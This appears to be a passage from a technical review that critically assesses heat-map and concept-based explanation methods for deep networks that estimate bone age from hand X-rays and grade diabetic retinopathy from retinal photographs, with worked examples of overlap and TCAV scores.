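Alternatively, the network may use the muscle to correct for exposure, even though the muscle alone reveals nothing about age. Suppose that a bone's brightness depends on its density and on the exposure of the X-ray, while the muscle's brightness depends only on exposure. In one X-ray, the bone's brightness is 150 and the muscle's is 50. In a second X-ray of the same hand, taken with a different exposure, they are 170 and 70. A network that subtracts the muscle's brightness from the bone's gets 100 both times. It is as sensitive to the muscle as to the bone, and it should be. Wang's maps count somewhat against this explanation, because the gradients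 switched between positive and negative from one pixel to the next. If the network were subtracting the muscle's overall brightness, the gradients in the muscle would mostly have the same sign.

A simpler explanation is that the network reacts most strongly where the image is most uniform. A single brighter pixel stands out on a plain black background, less so in smooth muscle, and even less among the edges and fine texture of bone. This would explain the extremes in Wang's figures. It might also explain the age trend, because a young child's wrist is still mostly cartilage, which looks fairly smooth on an X-ray. If so, the result that best matches the atlases might be unrelated to the carpal bones. Comparing the gradients on the carpal bones with those in the gaps between them would help test this explanation, but Wang reports only the average for the whole wrist.

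### Sensitivity and use

Whatever the cause, sensitivity to a pixel is different from use of it. The background pixels were black in every image, so their brightness can't have helped the network tell one boy from another, however strongly it would react to a change. (The outline of the black area could have helped, since it follows the shape of the hand.)

A gradient also describes only the effect of a very small change in brightness. If the average background sensitivity held from 0 to 200, and every pixel pushed the prediction in the same direction, a lead marker of 10 by 10 pixels with a brightness of 200 would shift the predicted age by 680 months, or almost 57 years. The real effect must be far smaller, and adding a marker and running the network again would measure it.

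Ignoring the signs inflates the figures further. If one pixel has a gradient of +0.009 and its neighbour −0.009, the average size is 0.009, yet brightening both pixels equally leaves the prediction unchanged. The muscle result is therefore decent evidence that fine noise there could disturb the prediction, but much weaker evidence that the network's estimates depend on the muscle. To show that they do, someone would have to cover the muscle, or replace it with another child's, and check whether the errors grow.

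### Occlusion and activation maps

Lee and colleagues did cover parts of the image. Their network sorts X-rays into one-year classes, and their occlusion maps show how much the probability of the class changed when a region was covered. This comes closer than a gradient does to measuring how much the network uses that region. But they mapped only X-rays that the network had placed in exactly the right year (57% of girls and 61% of boys), then picked six maps to represent each stage of development. Maps selected this way can illustrate a trend but not establish it. The study also excluded children under five, the ages at which the carpal bones are most informative. In the results section, the team describes the match with radiologists' regions as partial, but they omit that qualification from the abstract.

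Wang describes two earlier sets of maps that differ in how much of the hand seems to matter. Larson and colleagues (2018) used gradients of the training error, and their example maps highlighted the joints. Ren and colleagues (2019) adapted Grad-CAM to a network that outputs an age. For bone ages between 37 and 144 months, their maps had a small, intense hot spot, as if the network based its estimate on a tiny part of the X-ray. Wang calls this a hypothesis that needs testing. The hypothesis is doubtful because Grad-CAM works on the last convolutional layer, where each number already combines information from a much larger part of the image, so a small bright spot doesn't mean that the network used only the pixels beneath it.

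Averaging heat maps over many images avoids the problem of selection. Kitamura and Pan (2022), in a letter to the journal *Radiology* titled *Artificial Intelligence Class Activation Mapping of Bone Age*, sorted 3,119 X-rays by age and averaged their Grad-CAM maps 30 at a time. They also plotted the average brightness of three regions (the carpal bones, the thumb and a knuckle joint) against age. The carpal bones became bright at a younger age in girls than in boys, consistent with girls' faster maturation. Kitamura and Pan recommend averaging because it reduces spurious associations, but it does so only in the map, not in the network. If the network responds to a marker on one X-ray in 30, the average hides the response, but that child's estimate is still wrong.

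In *The uncovered biases and errors in clinical determination of bone age*, Bai, Gao and colleagues (2022) also averaged Grad-CAM maps, after aligning the hands so that the same bones overlapped. They compared the averages with the atlas by eye and found a poor match. The table shows their results for boys alongside Lee's and the attention weights from Cao and colleagues, whose network divides the hand into 17 regions. The stages correspond only roughly across studies.

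| Stage | What the atlas points to | Lee (occlusion) | Bai (Grad-CAM) | Cao (attention weights) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | Carpal bones | Carpal bones; middle and end bones of the fingers | Age 5: finger bones more than carpal bones | Mainly the wrist |
| Middle | Growth plates of the fingers, metacarpals and radius | Finger bones, with less on the carpal bones | Age 14: carpal bones | Fairly even |
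| Late | Radius and ulna | Wrist, where the radius and ulna close last | Age 18: carpal bones | Finger bones nearest the palm; radius and ulna |

Bai's maps are nearly the reverse of the atlas, highlighting the fingers in small children and the carpal bones in teenagers. Yet the best of the team's three networks differed from the radiologists' readings by only 0.42 years on average, compared with 0.68 years for Wang's, whose sensitivity followed the atlas more closely. The comparison is rough because the two studies tested different children, but it does not support the idea that a network with a more clinical-looking map is more accurate.

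It's hard to say why the maps disagree, because each team used a different network, mapping method and set of X-rays. Running the methods on one network and one set of X-rays would show how much the choice of method matters.

Some of the disagreement may arise because activation maps are coarse. The growth plates of the radius and ulna lie right beside the carpal bones, and a coarse map could easily blur the two. *Automatic Evaluation of Bone Age Using Hand Radiographs and Pancorporal Radiographs* (Andleeb, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) describes a network whose last convolutional grid has 9 by 9 cells for the whole X-ray. Each cell covers about 33 by 33 pixels of the input, so a map from that layer can't distinguish a growth plate from the bone on either side.

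Coarse labels cause a similar problem. In *Attention-Guided Discriminative Region Localization and Label Distribution Learning for Bone Age Assessment*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2020) use attention maps to find the most useful parts of the hand, which they report are the carpal and metacarpal bones. But Wang found that the middle of the metacarpals was the least sensitive region. Both findings could be right if the ends of the metacarpals matter but the shafts don't.

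### Maps for scoliosis patients

Andleeb's team trained their network on the RSNA images and applied it to 257 patients with adolescent scoliosis, a curvature of the spine whose treatment depends partly on how much growth remains. They made the heat maps with Score-CAM, which doesn't use gradients. It turns each grid in a convolutional layer into a mask, lays the mask over the X-ray, and weights the mask by the network's output for the masked image.

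The article shows some of these maps and states that they highlight the key bone regions, but it gives no measure of how closely they match those regions. The maps also reverse the usual colours, with blue for the most important areas and red for the least, so a doctor used to other heat maps could easily read them backwards.

It is also unclear which images the reported accuracy applies to. The abstract gives an average error of 4.87 months for the scoliosis patients, but a table in the results gives the same figure for the RSNA images. The scoliosis patients' bone ages came from BoneXpert, a commercial program, so a close match would show agreement with that program, not with radiologists.

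### Hands with growth disorders

The network in *Deeplasia* learned from X-rays of mostly healthy hands. Its developers then tested it on 568 images from 189 children with seven genetic disorders that affect growth, including achondroplasia, which causes short limbs and unusually shaped hands. To show how the network reaches its estimates, they published plain-gradient maps for ten girls aged 7 to 11, eight with a growth disorder and two without. The maps mainly mark the joints and the carpal bones. The pattern looks the same in affected and unaffected hands, so the developers conclude that the disorders don't change the features the network extracts.

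Ten pictures can't support such a broad conclusion, especially after the processing that the *Deeplasia* supplement describes. The developers discarded the signs of the gradients, blurred each map with a kernel 5% as wide as the image, then capped the highest values and removed the lowest. This blurring can merge a growth plate with the surrounding bone, so joints of different shapes could produce similar maps. Since all ten girls were close in age, the maps also can't show whether the network relies on different parts of the image at different ages.

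The supplement also gives the ten predictions, two of which are off by more than a year. The network predicted 105 months for a girl whose growth was restricted before birth, where the reference was 120, and 101 months for a girl with Silver-Russell syndrome, where the reference was 114. If these maps look like the others, as the developers say, a doctor could not have detected the errors from them.

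The network's accuracy is much stronger evidence in its favor. On the 568 images, its average error was 5.84 months, measured against the mean of two specialists' estimates, which differed by 9.5 months. *Artificial intelligence in bone age assessment* describes BoneXpert as outlining the bones and calculating a separate bone age for each. BoneXpert rejected 11 of 25 images with achondroplasia and 7 of 30 with pseudohypoparathyroidism, a hormonal disorder. Deeplasia estimated bone age for all 18 rejected images, with an average error of 9.4 months.

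In another result in the supplement, the developers trained a version of the network to identify the child's sex, and it was right for 93% of the RSNA test images. Hand X-rays therefore contain information besides the signs in an atlas. This makes it a realistic possibility that, as Lee and colleagues had warned about their own network, a bone-age network might use unknown features that lie in the same regions as the familiar ones.

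Wang, Lee, Bai and the Deeplasia team also removed the area outside the hand before training. *Residual attention based network for hand bone age assessment* describes the same step and explains that it keeps objects such as X-ray tags from interfering with the network. This is a sensible precaution, but with any tags removed, the maps provide no evidence of how these networks would have responded to them.

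### Networks built around the bones

Some researchers build the clinical regions into the network instead of looking for them afterwards. *Doctor Imitator* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2021) follows the Tanner-Whitehouse method. Its network locates 17 points on the hand, scores each one and adds up the weighted scores to get the bone age. It was trained on overall bone ages, without scores from doctors, and its average error on the RSNA images was 4.30 months. Doctors can read the scores directly, so they have less need for a heat map.

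To test whether the scores mean what a doctor would take them to mean, the team compared them with doctors' scores for 11 regions on 38 X-rays. The two sets of scores rise and fall together on a graph, but they are plotted on separate scales, and the team gives no measure of how closely they match. This is weak evidence because every region matures as a child grows. Doctors' scores would therefore be higher for older children, as would almost any set of scores that added up to an accurate bone age.

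Another of the team's experiments suggests that grouping similar joints together contributes little to accuracy. The network processes similar joints with the same filters, as a doctor would judge them by the same criteria. In a simplified version of the network, grouping the joints at random raised the error only from 4.86 to 4.99 months.

The network of Cao and colleagues benefited more from anatomy. Linking its 17 regions as the skeleton does gave an error of 4.82 months, while linking every region to every other gave 5.49 months. Its attention weights can fall only on regions the designers selected, so some agreement with radiologists is guaranteed. But the network learned from the data how the balance between regions should shift as the child matures, so its resemblance to the atlas in that respect is a real finding. However, the network also receives the whole hand as a separate input,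 through which it could use features outside those regions.

Bone-age models can be accurate without this structure. Deeplasia has no built-in regions and had an error of 3.87 months on the RSNA test images, though these have more reliable labels than the images Cao's team used.

A harder test would use children whose wrist and fingers differ in maturity, because their estimated bone age depends on which region is used. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2020) tested a network on Chinese children with abnormal growth, and its largest disagreements with experts included cases where the carpal and finger bones were maturing at different rates. The network's predictions for such children would show which region it mostly relies on, without a heat map. For example, if a group had carpal bones typical of age seven and finger bones typical of age nine, estimates clustered near seven would mean that the network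 relies mostly on the wrist, and estimates clustered near nine would mean that it relies mostly on the fingers.

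## Retinal models: scoring heat maps against lesions marked by experts

Experts have outlined individual lesions on thousands of retinal photographs, so researchers can score retinal heat maps more strictly than heat maps of the hand. A retinal map is also less likely to overlap the marked regions by chance, because lesions cover only a small part of most photographs, while the regions that radiologists examine cover about 84% of a hand. Published scores are mostly low, and the best mapping method depends on the network, the type of lesion and the measure of overlap. One kind of network, which builds its prediction from small patches, scores much higher, but on a lenient measure.

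### How overlap becomes a number

An expert's outline amounts to a grid of ones (lesion) and zeros (everything else). A heat map has a graded score at every pixel, so researchers usually pick a threshold and treat every pixel above it as marked. The most common measure of overlap is then intersection over union (IoU):

IoU = |P ∩ G| / |P ∪ G|

P is the set of pixels that the heat map marks, and G is the set inside the expert's outlines. The score divides the number of pixels in both sets by the number in at least one. A perfect match scores 1 and no overlap scores 0. The related Dice score divides twice the shared area by the sum of the two areas. Some studies report the Dice loss, which is 1 minus the Dice score, so lower is better.

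Take a photograph of 512 by 512 pixels whose only lesion is a microaneurysm of 3 by 3 pixels. Suppose the network's last convolutional grid has 16 by 16 cells, so that each cell of a Grad-CAM map covers 32 by 32 pixels. Three maps of this photograph would score as follows:

| What the map marks | Pixels marked | Pixels shared with the lesion | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| The one coarse cell that contains the lesion | 1,024 | 9 | 9/1,024 = 0.009 |
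| A 3-by-3 square, one pixel too far to the right | 9 | 6 | 6/12 = 0.5 |
| A 3-by-3 square right beside the lesion | 9 | 0 | 0 |

The coarse map marks only the right cell but scores close to zero. The third map scores exactly zero, even though a doctor who followed it would also find the lesion at once.

IoU measures overlap in pixels, so one large lesion can count for more than many small ones. Suppose another eye has one hard exudate of 2,000 pixels and ten microaneurysms of 9 pixels each. A map that perfectly covers only the exudate scores 0.96, while one that perfectly covers only the ten microaneurysms scores 0.04.

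Other measures don't need a fixed threshold. Precision is the share of marked pixels that lie in a lesion, and recall is the share of lesion pixels that the map marks. Lowering the threshold raises recall and usually lowers precision. Plotting one against the other for every threshold gives a curve, and the area under it is 1 if every lesion pixel scores higher than every healthy pixel. For a random map, the area is about equal to the lesions' share of the image. A simpler measure, the hit rate, is the share of images in which the map's brightest pixel falls inside an outline.

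### Three networks and ten mapping methods

Van Craenendonck, Elen and colleagues (2020), in *Systematic Comparison of Heatmapping Techniques in Deep Learning*, devised a score based on regions to compare coarse and fine maps fairly. They lay a 10-by-10 grid over the photograph, add up the heat in each cell and take the 15 hottest. They do the same with the experts' lesion pixels. The score is the share of the experts' top cells that are also among the map's. Microaneurysms make up only 1% of the outlined pixels, so each microaneurysm pixel gets 47 times the weight of a haemorrhage pixel.

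The team trained three common network designs (VGG16, InceptionV3 and ResNet50) on 68,074 EyePACS photographs and applied ten heat-map methods to each. They scored the maps on the 81 IDRiD photographs with outlined lesions, using 54 to choose settings and 27 as a test. The 30 combinations of network and method scored between 0.21 and 0.51 on the 54 photographs. Picking 15 cells at random would score 0.15 on average, so the weakest combinations were not far above chance.

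VGG16 with Grad-CAM had the top score, 0.51, and scored 0.48 on the test images. Even so, it missed about half of the cells that mattered most to the experts. Grad-CAM also had an advantage, because the team tried it on every layer of the network and kept the best one. They searched 16 settings for layer-wise relevance propagation too, but describe no such search for the other eight methods.

The best combination depended on the lesion. VGG16 with Grad-CAM did best on haemorrhages and hard exudates. ResNet50 with Guided Backprop did best on microaneurysms, scoring 0.42. Guided Backprop is a version of the gradient map that passes only positive signals back through the network. ResNet50 with SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient maps of many noisy copies of the image, did best on soft exudates but scored only 0.29.

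VGG16's heat maps scored higher than the other networks' with most methods, usually by 0.05 to 0.1. But InceptionV3 was slightly better at grading, with a kappa of 0.82 compared with 0.79. As with the bone-age networks, the network with more clinical-looking maps did not make better predictions.

A map loses points for marking beaded veins, IRMA or new vessels because the IDRiD outlines leave them out, so some of the apparent misses may not be real. The missing outlines can't explain every low score, however, because in one of the two worst cases the map missed a large bleed.

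### Similar scores from very different maps

Ayhan, Kümmerle and colleagues (2021), in *Clinical Validation of Saliency Maps for Understanding Deep Neural Networks in Ophthalmology*, used the same 81 photographs but gave their networks an easier task, detecting whether an eye has any retinopathy. They trained five copies each of ResNet50 and InceptionV3 and averaged each set of five maps. All the networks classified all 81 photographs correctly. They then compared 14 mapping methods by Dice loss, using the display setting that gave each method its lowest loss. They chose these settings on the same 81 photographs, so the reported losses are probably a little too low.

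Guided Backprop and SmoothGrad scored best, with no significant difference between them. Integrated gradients came third, with an average loss 0.059 higher than Guided Backprop's. Despite their similar scores, Guided Backprop almost always highlighted lesions, mainly microaneurysms and haemorrhages, while SmoothGrad often followed the blood vessels and captured fewer lesions. The near tie is partly due to the display setting, which the team tuned on all the lesions together. This made the marks on tiny lesions spread well beyond their outlines and reduced Guided Backprop's lead.

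Ayhan and colleagues also tested whether the marked areas affected the prediction. They divided each photograph into 64 patches and replaced them with random noise, four at a time, starting with the patches that had the highest total score. The better a map identifies what the network uses, the faster the output should fall. For comparison, they repeated the test with the experts' outlines in place of a heat map.

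Guided Backprop did best again, and the experts' outlines were not significantly worse. SmoothGrad, which had come second for overlap with the experts, came last of the 14 methods and did significantly worse than the outlines. A map with high overlap therefore may not show what affects the model's output. The test was crude, though, because noise had replaced 40 of the 64 patches by the step at which the team compared the methods.

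The same team ran a finer version of the test, with 4-by-4-pixel patches, on cross-sectional scans of eyes with wet macular degeneration, a different disease, in which fluid collects in or under the retina. Once noise had covered the fluid the experts had outlined, replacing more patches in the experts' order lowered the networks' output no faster than replacing patches at random. Replacing them in the heat maps' order lowered it further. The networks were probably also using the shape of the fovea, the centre of the macula, which the experts had not marked.

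The maps tended to highlight small lesions and left some very large haemorrhages almost completely unmarked. Ayhan and colleagues suggest that the networks had learned an efficient rule, since a few small lesions are enough to show that an eye has retinopathy. That is plausible, but gradient-based methods can also mark the edge of a lesion and leave its interior blank, so the maps may have failed to show large haemorrhages that the networks did use.

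The maps also varied between copies of the same network. The five ResNet50 copies were about equally accurate on photographs from other collections (84% to 86%), but in one example, the maps from two copies marked a soft exudate that the other three did not. Chance details of training can therefore affect which lesions a map shows. The maps in this example also marked two haemorrhages that the experts had not outlined, and the overlap score counts these as errors.

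Guided Backprop is also not a safe choice for every network. It lost its clear advantage when the team repeated the tests with EfficientNet, a newer design.

### The same methods on a different network

In *Visual explanations for the detection of diabetic retinopathy from retinal fundus images*, Boreiko, Ilanchezian and colleagues applied the same heat-map methods to different networks. They trained one ResNet50 in the usual way and another to be robust, meaning that small, deliberately chosen changes to the pixels should not alter its prediction. A third model averaged the two networks' probabilities. They set the thresholds on 40 of the IDRiD photographs and measured IoU on the other 41.

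| Model | Accuracy on EyePACS | IoU, Guided Backprop | IoU, integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 89.5% | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| Robust network | 78.4% | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| Average of the two | 89.7% | 0.15 | 0.14 |

If a map marked as many pixels as the experts did, an IoU of 0.09 would mean that about one in six of its marked pixels was in a lesion, and 0.15 would mean about one in four. The robust network's maps matched the experts' markings better, even though its predictions were much worse.

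The averaged model's heat maps need careful reading, even though the model appears to combine the best of both networks. Its accuracy is close to that of the ordinary network, and it is nearly as easy to fool with small changes, so the ordinary network seems to determine most of its decisions. But when the ordinary network's confidence is already very high, its gradients are close to zero, and the robust network can dominate the map. A doctor might then see an explanation that comes mostly from the less accurate network.

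### Does the network follow the grading scale?

Biswas and colleagues asked whether a network that assigns all five grades uses the criteria of the international scale. They trained a small network, MobileNet, on 35,126 EyePACS photographs and examined its Grad-CAM and integrated-gradients maps for 103 IDRiD test photographs. The network graded 83% of the EyePACS test images correctly, but only 51 of the 103 IDRiD photographs.

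The researchers first went through the maps by eye and recorded whether at least one lesion of each type lit up. The network did respond to lesions, often without getting the grade right:

- In the five mild cases, Grad-CAM highlighted microaneurysms in four and integrated gradients in three. The network graded all five wrongly.
- In the 32 moderate cases, the two methods highlighted exudates in 21 and 23. The network graded six correctly.
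- In the 13 proliferative cases, both methods highlighted haemorrhages in 12. The maps showed a response to new vessels, which define this grade, in eight cases, and the network graded half of those eight correctly.

The maps also highlighted the optic disc and the macula, especially in healthy eyes, where there are no lesions to overlap with. Biswas and colleagues conclude that the network recognises lesions but does not consistently follow the scale. Heat maps alone can't establish the second claim, because a highlighted haemorrhage doesn't show whether the network takes account of the number and spread of haemorrhages, which can decide between grades 2 and 3. The network's wrong grades are better evidence that it doesn't apply the criteria properly.

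Checking maps by eye is slow, so the team also automated the comparison. They kept the top 10% of pixels in each Grad-CAM map and the top 3% in each integrated-gradients map, and compared these with lesion outlines drawn by other networks. In their worked example, the overlap (IoU) was 0.0052 for one type of lesion and 0.0188 for another. They therefore counted a lesion type as highlighted if even one pixel matched.

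That rule is too easy to satisfy. Suppose a photograph has ten microaneurysms of 9 pixels each, and a map marks 3% of all pixels at random. The chance that at least one marked pixel lands on a microaneurysm is 1 − 0.97⁹⁰, or about 94%. Maps of eyes with more severe disease pass even more easily because those eyes have more lesions. High counts from the automatic check mean little unless they are compared with the result for a random map.

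The automatic check often disagreed with the check by eye. Biswas and colleagues measured agreement with kappa and found many values of exactly zero. They blame mistakes in the automatic outlines, which marked exudates and haemorrhages even in healthy eyes. But kappa is also zero whenever one check gives the same answer for every image and the other doesn't, which can easily happen when almost every image passes a test. The team repeated the automatic comparison with human outlines from the Retinal-Lesions dataset and got similar results, but they still used the one-pixel rule.

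Most of the IDRiD test photographs also had small spots in the same positions, probably from dust or smudges on the camera lens. In the examples shown, the maps highlighted one of these spots in every grade except mild, most clearly with integrated gradients. The network had trained on photographs from other cameras, so it is unlikely to have learned this spot as a shortcut. It may have misidentified the spot as a small lesion, in which case it was relying on the right kind of feature but detecting one that wasn't there.

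### What would a good score be?

Two experts' outlines of the same lesions don't match perfectly, so a heat map that scores below 1 may still match the outlines about as well as a person would. None of the four retinal comparisons above scored a second group of ophthalmologists against the same outlines. Two X-ray studies did include radiologists as a benchmark.

In *Gradient-Based Saliency Maps Are Not Trustworthy Visual Explanations*, Venkatesh, Mutasa and colleagues (2024) tested six mapping methods on X-rays of the arm, shoulder and hand. Three radiologists drew boxes around abnormalities such as fractures, arthritis and metal implants, and their consensus served as the reference. The area under the precision-recall curve ranged from 0.438 for SmoothGrad to 0.590 for XRAI, which scores regions instead of single pixels. The radiologists averaged 0.816. They seem to have been scored against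 a consensus they helped set, which would raise their average, but the gap is large.

The radiologists' boxes overlapped with an average IoU of only 0.613, so a heat map with an IoU of 0.6 on these images would match one radiologist's boxes about as well as another radiologist's boxes do. The same score would look mediocre if the target were 1.

The choice of measure can also change the conclusion. Venkatesh, Mutasa and colleagues called the methods' ability to locate abnormalities reasonable in an earlier conference abstract on the same project, *Can We Trust Saliency Maps to “Explain” Deep Learning Algorithms*. They reported scores of 0.755 to 0.863 for the area under a different curve, which plots recall against the share of normal pixels that the map marks by mistake. This score can be high even when the map is imprecise, if the abnormality is small. Suppose the abnormality fills 1% of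 an image, and a map marks all of it along with five times as many normal pixels. The map wrongly marks only about 5% of the normal pixels, but its precision is just 17%.

In a chest X-ray benchmark, two radiologists drew the reference outlines for ten kinds of finding, and three others outlined the same findings independently. All seven heat-map methods did worse overall than those three. Grad-CAM with the DenseNet121 network was generally the best combination, but on average it fell 24% short of the three radiologists on IoU and 29% short on hit rate.

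The radiologists' highest IoU was 0.72, for enlarged hearts. Grad-CAM had a higher IoU than the radiologists on two of the ten findings, but never a higher hit rate. Grad-CAM trailed the radiologists most on small findings and complicated shapes. For lung lesions, its IoU was 76% lower than theirs. This is a bad sign for retinal maps, because a microaneurysm takes up far less of its image than most findings on a chest X-ray.

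Accurate classification didn't guarantee a good heat map. The network detected tubes, pacemakers and other devices very accurately, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.969, but the brightest point of its Grad-CAM map fell on the device in only about 36% of images.

### Networks whose map is part of the prediction

The maps described so far come from a separate calculation after the network has made its prediction. Djoumessi, Ilanchezian and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Activations for Interpretable Disease Grading*, instead use a network that has to produce a map in order to make a prediction. Their design, the sparse BagNet, works as follows:

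1. The network treats the photograph as many overlapping patches of 33 by 33 pixels.
2. It gives each patch an evidence score for each class, without using anything outside the patch.
3. It averages the scores for each class over all the patches.
4. It converts the averages into probabilities.

In symbols, the total for class c is

l_c = (1/N²) Σ_ij A_c(i, j)

where A_c(i, j) is the evidence for class c from the patch at position (i, j) in an N-by-N grid. The grid of evidence scores is the heat map. Like the scores from integrated gradients, these add up to something definite, but they don't depend on a baseline. If a patch has a score of zero for a class, it contributes nothing to that class's total.

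An ordinary BagNet gives small positive or negative scores to much of the retina, which makes its map hard to read. The sparse version discourages this by adding a penalty to the error that training tries to reduce:

Loss = prediction error + λ Σ |A_c(i, j)|

The sum covers all patches and classes. A larger λ pushes more of the scores towards zero and usually lowers accuracy. When detecting disease that needs referral, the sparse version was right for 92.8% of images, compared with 93.6% for the ordinary BagNet and 94.2% for a ResNet-50. It caught 75% of the cases that needed referral, while the ResNet-50 caught 81%.

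The team calculated what share of the patches with positive evidence contained a lesion marked by an ophthalmologist. On 15 photographs, this precision was 0.791 for the sparse version and 0.219 for the ordinary one. When the ophthalmologist looked again at the patches counted as errors, she decided that almost all of them probably did contain a lesion. This time she knew that the network had picked them, which may have influenced her.

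The penalty made the network much worse at detecting severe retinopathy when it had to assign all five grades. The sparse version classified none of the severe cases correctly and labelled about 95% of them moderate, while the ordinary BagNet classified 52% correctly. Djoumessi and colleagues think the design is unsuited to the larger lesions of advanced disease. But the ordinary BagNet uses patches of the same size, so patch size can't be the whole explanation. Severe cases made up only 3% of the images, and detecting them may require evidence from many parts of the retina. The penalty discourages the use of such widespread evidence, so training may have reached a lower overall loss by leaving those cases misclassified.

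Djoumessi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *An inherently interpretable AI model improves screening speed and accuracy*, trained a sparse BagNet to detect any retinopathy, including mild cases. It was almost as accurate as a ResNet-50 (90.6% against 91.4%). The team drew up to 12 boxes per photograph around the patches with the most evidence of retinopathy and checked how many contained a marked lesion. For comparison, they also drew boxes from Guided Backprop maps of the ResNet-50. A later section describes their experiment in which ophthalmologists used the BagNet boxes as an aid to diagnosis.

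| Photographs | Precision, sparse BagNet | Precision, Guided Backprop |
|---|---|---|
| EyePACS, 65 images marked by three ophthalmologists | 0.960 | 0.656 |
| DDR | 0.965 | 0.249 |
| DIARETDB1 | 0.881 | 0.000 |
| FGADR | 0.872 | 0.336 |
| IDRiD | 0.804 | 0.140 |
| E-Ophtha | 0.656 | 0.030 |

The article's table gives 0.941 for the first BagNet figure, but this may be an error, because 0.941 is also the lower end of the confidence interval around 0.960. The low result on E-Ophtha probably reflects missing labels, because that dataset marks only microaneurysms and exudates. On the 65 EyePACS images, precision was 0.970 for moderate retinopathy but 0.783 for mild retinopathy, which has fewer lesions.

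The Guided Backprop results on the outside datasets look too low. Ayhan and colleagues had found that its maps almost always highlighted lesions in the IDRiD photographs, but in this comparison only 14% of its boxes contained one. On DIARETDB1, none did, although even boxes placed at random should sometimes hit a lesion. A technical fault in the comparison could explain this. The figures for the 65 EyePACS photographs are more believable, and the BagNet still has a clear lead on them.

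Its precision of 0.960 is not comparable with the IoU values of 0.08 to 0.15 from other networks, because a box of 33 by 33 pixels around a microaneurysm of 3 by 3 pixels counts as correct but has an IoU of only 0.008. Precision also doesn't count lesions outside the boxes, so a map with one correct box and fifty missed lesions would have perfect precision. The team deliberately left out recall, arguing that a doctor who checks a diagnosis doesn't need a complete list of lesions. That is reasonable for deciding whether an eye has any retinopathy, but less so for grading, where the number and spread of the lesions matter.

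A correct box also doesn't show which sign the network responded to, because the network gives the whole patch a single score for each class.

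## Concept tests on retinopathy: does the grade depend on the signs doctors name?

Heat maps can't show which sign a network responded to, so researchers also test directly whether its grade depends on particular signs. On retinal photographs, the results of these concept tests have mostly matched the grading criteria. This is fairly weak evidence that the network relies on the signs doctors name, because the usual score ignores the size of the effect, and because signs of retinopathy occur together so often that a test for one can pick up another.

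### From example images to a score

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, introduced testing with concept activation vectors, or TCAV. The test works on a finished network and leaves its weights alone:

1. Choose a sign and collect two sets of example images, one that shows the sign and one of random images.
2. Run all the images through the network and record their activations at one layer.
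3. Train a linear classifier to separate the two sets. It gives each activation a weight, adds up the weighted activations, and predicts that the sign is present if the total exceeds a threshold.
4. Use the list of weights as the concept activation vector. It points from the random images towards the images with the sign.
5. Take a set of photographs of one grade. For each, calculate the directional derivative, which is the rate at which the output for that grade changes as the activations move along the vector.
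6. Count the photographs for which this rate is positive. Their share is the TCAV score.

In symbols,

S(x) = ∇h(a) · v

TCAV score = (number of photographs with S(x) > 0) / (number of photographs)

Here a is the list of activations for photograph x, h is the output for the grade, ∇h(a) is the gradient of that output with respect to the activations, and v is the concept vector. The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results.

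Take a layer with only two activations and a haemorrhage vector of (0.6, 0.8). Five photographs of the same grade might give these results:

| Photograph | Gradient | Calculation | S(x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 0.6 + 0 | 0.6 |
| 2 | (0, 1) | 0 + 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 3 | (−1, 0.5) | −0.6 + 0.4 | −0.2 |
| 4 | (2, −1) | 1.2 − 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 5 | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.3 + 0.4 | 0.7 |

Four of the five products are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.8. The score is the share of photographs for which the network's output would move in the expected direction, regardless of how far. If every gradient were a thousand times smaller, four products would still be positive and the score would still be 0.8. A network that barely responds to haemorrhages can therefore have the same score as one that depends on them heavily.

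Two sets of random images also produce a vector that can be scored. To guard against such meaningless scores, Kim and colleagues repeat the procedure with many random sets, typically 500, and use a t-test to check whether the average score differs from 0.5. In their tests on everyday photographs, this removed a spurious high score for dots in pictures of zebras. But passing the test only shows that an effect is stable, and it may still be small. If 500 scores have a standard deviation of 0.1, an average of 0.52 gives a t-value of about 4.5, which passes easily.

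### Reading importance from heat maps

Kim and colleagues tried TCAV on a case where they roughly knew the answer. They trained four networks on photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a word written at the bottom. The word always matched the picture for one network, but was random in some or all of the images for the others. They then tested the networks on photographs without captions, since a network that relied on the words should do much worse without them. All four networks relied more on the picture than on the word to recognise cabs, and the TCAV scores matched this. For cucumbers, the relative importance of picture and word differed between the networks, and the scores closely matched those differences.

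The team also showed 50 people recruited online heat maps for two of these networks, made with integrated gradients and SmoothGrad. The participants rated how important the picture and the caption were to each network. With the maps, they were right only 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. They were very confident in their wrong answers about as often as in their right ones.

This is good evidence that untrained people can't judge relative importance from a heat map by eye. It doesn't show that TCAV is easier to understand, because none of the participants saw TCAV scores. The comparison also put integrated gradients at a disadvantage, because participants had to estimate the total scores for the caption and for the rest of the image from a picture, when a program could have added them up.

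### The first test on retinopathy

Kim and colleagues then tested a network that assigns the five retinopathy grades. At grade 4, the signs that doctors associate with that grade scored high and an irrelevant sign scored low. At grade 1, microaneurysms scored high, as expected, but so did a sign labelled HMA (usually short for haemorrhages and microaneurysms together), which is more common at grade 2. The network often graded these eyes as 2, and the team connects this error with the high HMA score. The one doctor they consulted said she would like to tell the model to give HMA less weight at grade 1. The team did not test whether this correction would reduce the errors.

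A high score for HMA at grade 1 is weak evidence that HMA causes the over-grading. As the paper defines the score, it means that more HMA would raise the output for grade 1, which by itself would help to keep these eyes at grade 1. HMA could still cause over-grading if it raised the output for grade 2 by more. For example, if a small step towards HMA adds 0.2 to the raw output for grade 1 and 0.5 to the raw output for grade 2, TCAV counts the photograph as a positive result for grade 1, even though the grade-2 output rose by more. Testing the explanation would require measuring the effect of HMA on the grade-2 output for the same eyes, which the paper doesn't report.

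A network's agreement with doctors can also hide a weakness. The paper's examples of diagnostic signs include scars from laser treatment for proliferative retinopathy. A laser scar is strong evidence that an eye has reached grade 4, but it is there because a doctor has already diagnosed and treated the disease. A network that relied on such scars would agree with doctors about treated eyes but might miss new blood vessels in an untreated one.

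### Six signs, grade by grade

In a fuller test, Storås and Sundgaard trained a DenseNet-121 network on photographs from four datasets. It gave the right grade for 81.2% of the test images. Its balanced accuracy was 62.3%. This measure averages the accuracy for each of the five grades, so rare grades count as much as common ones.

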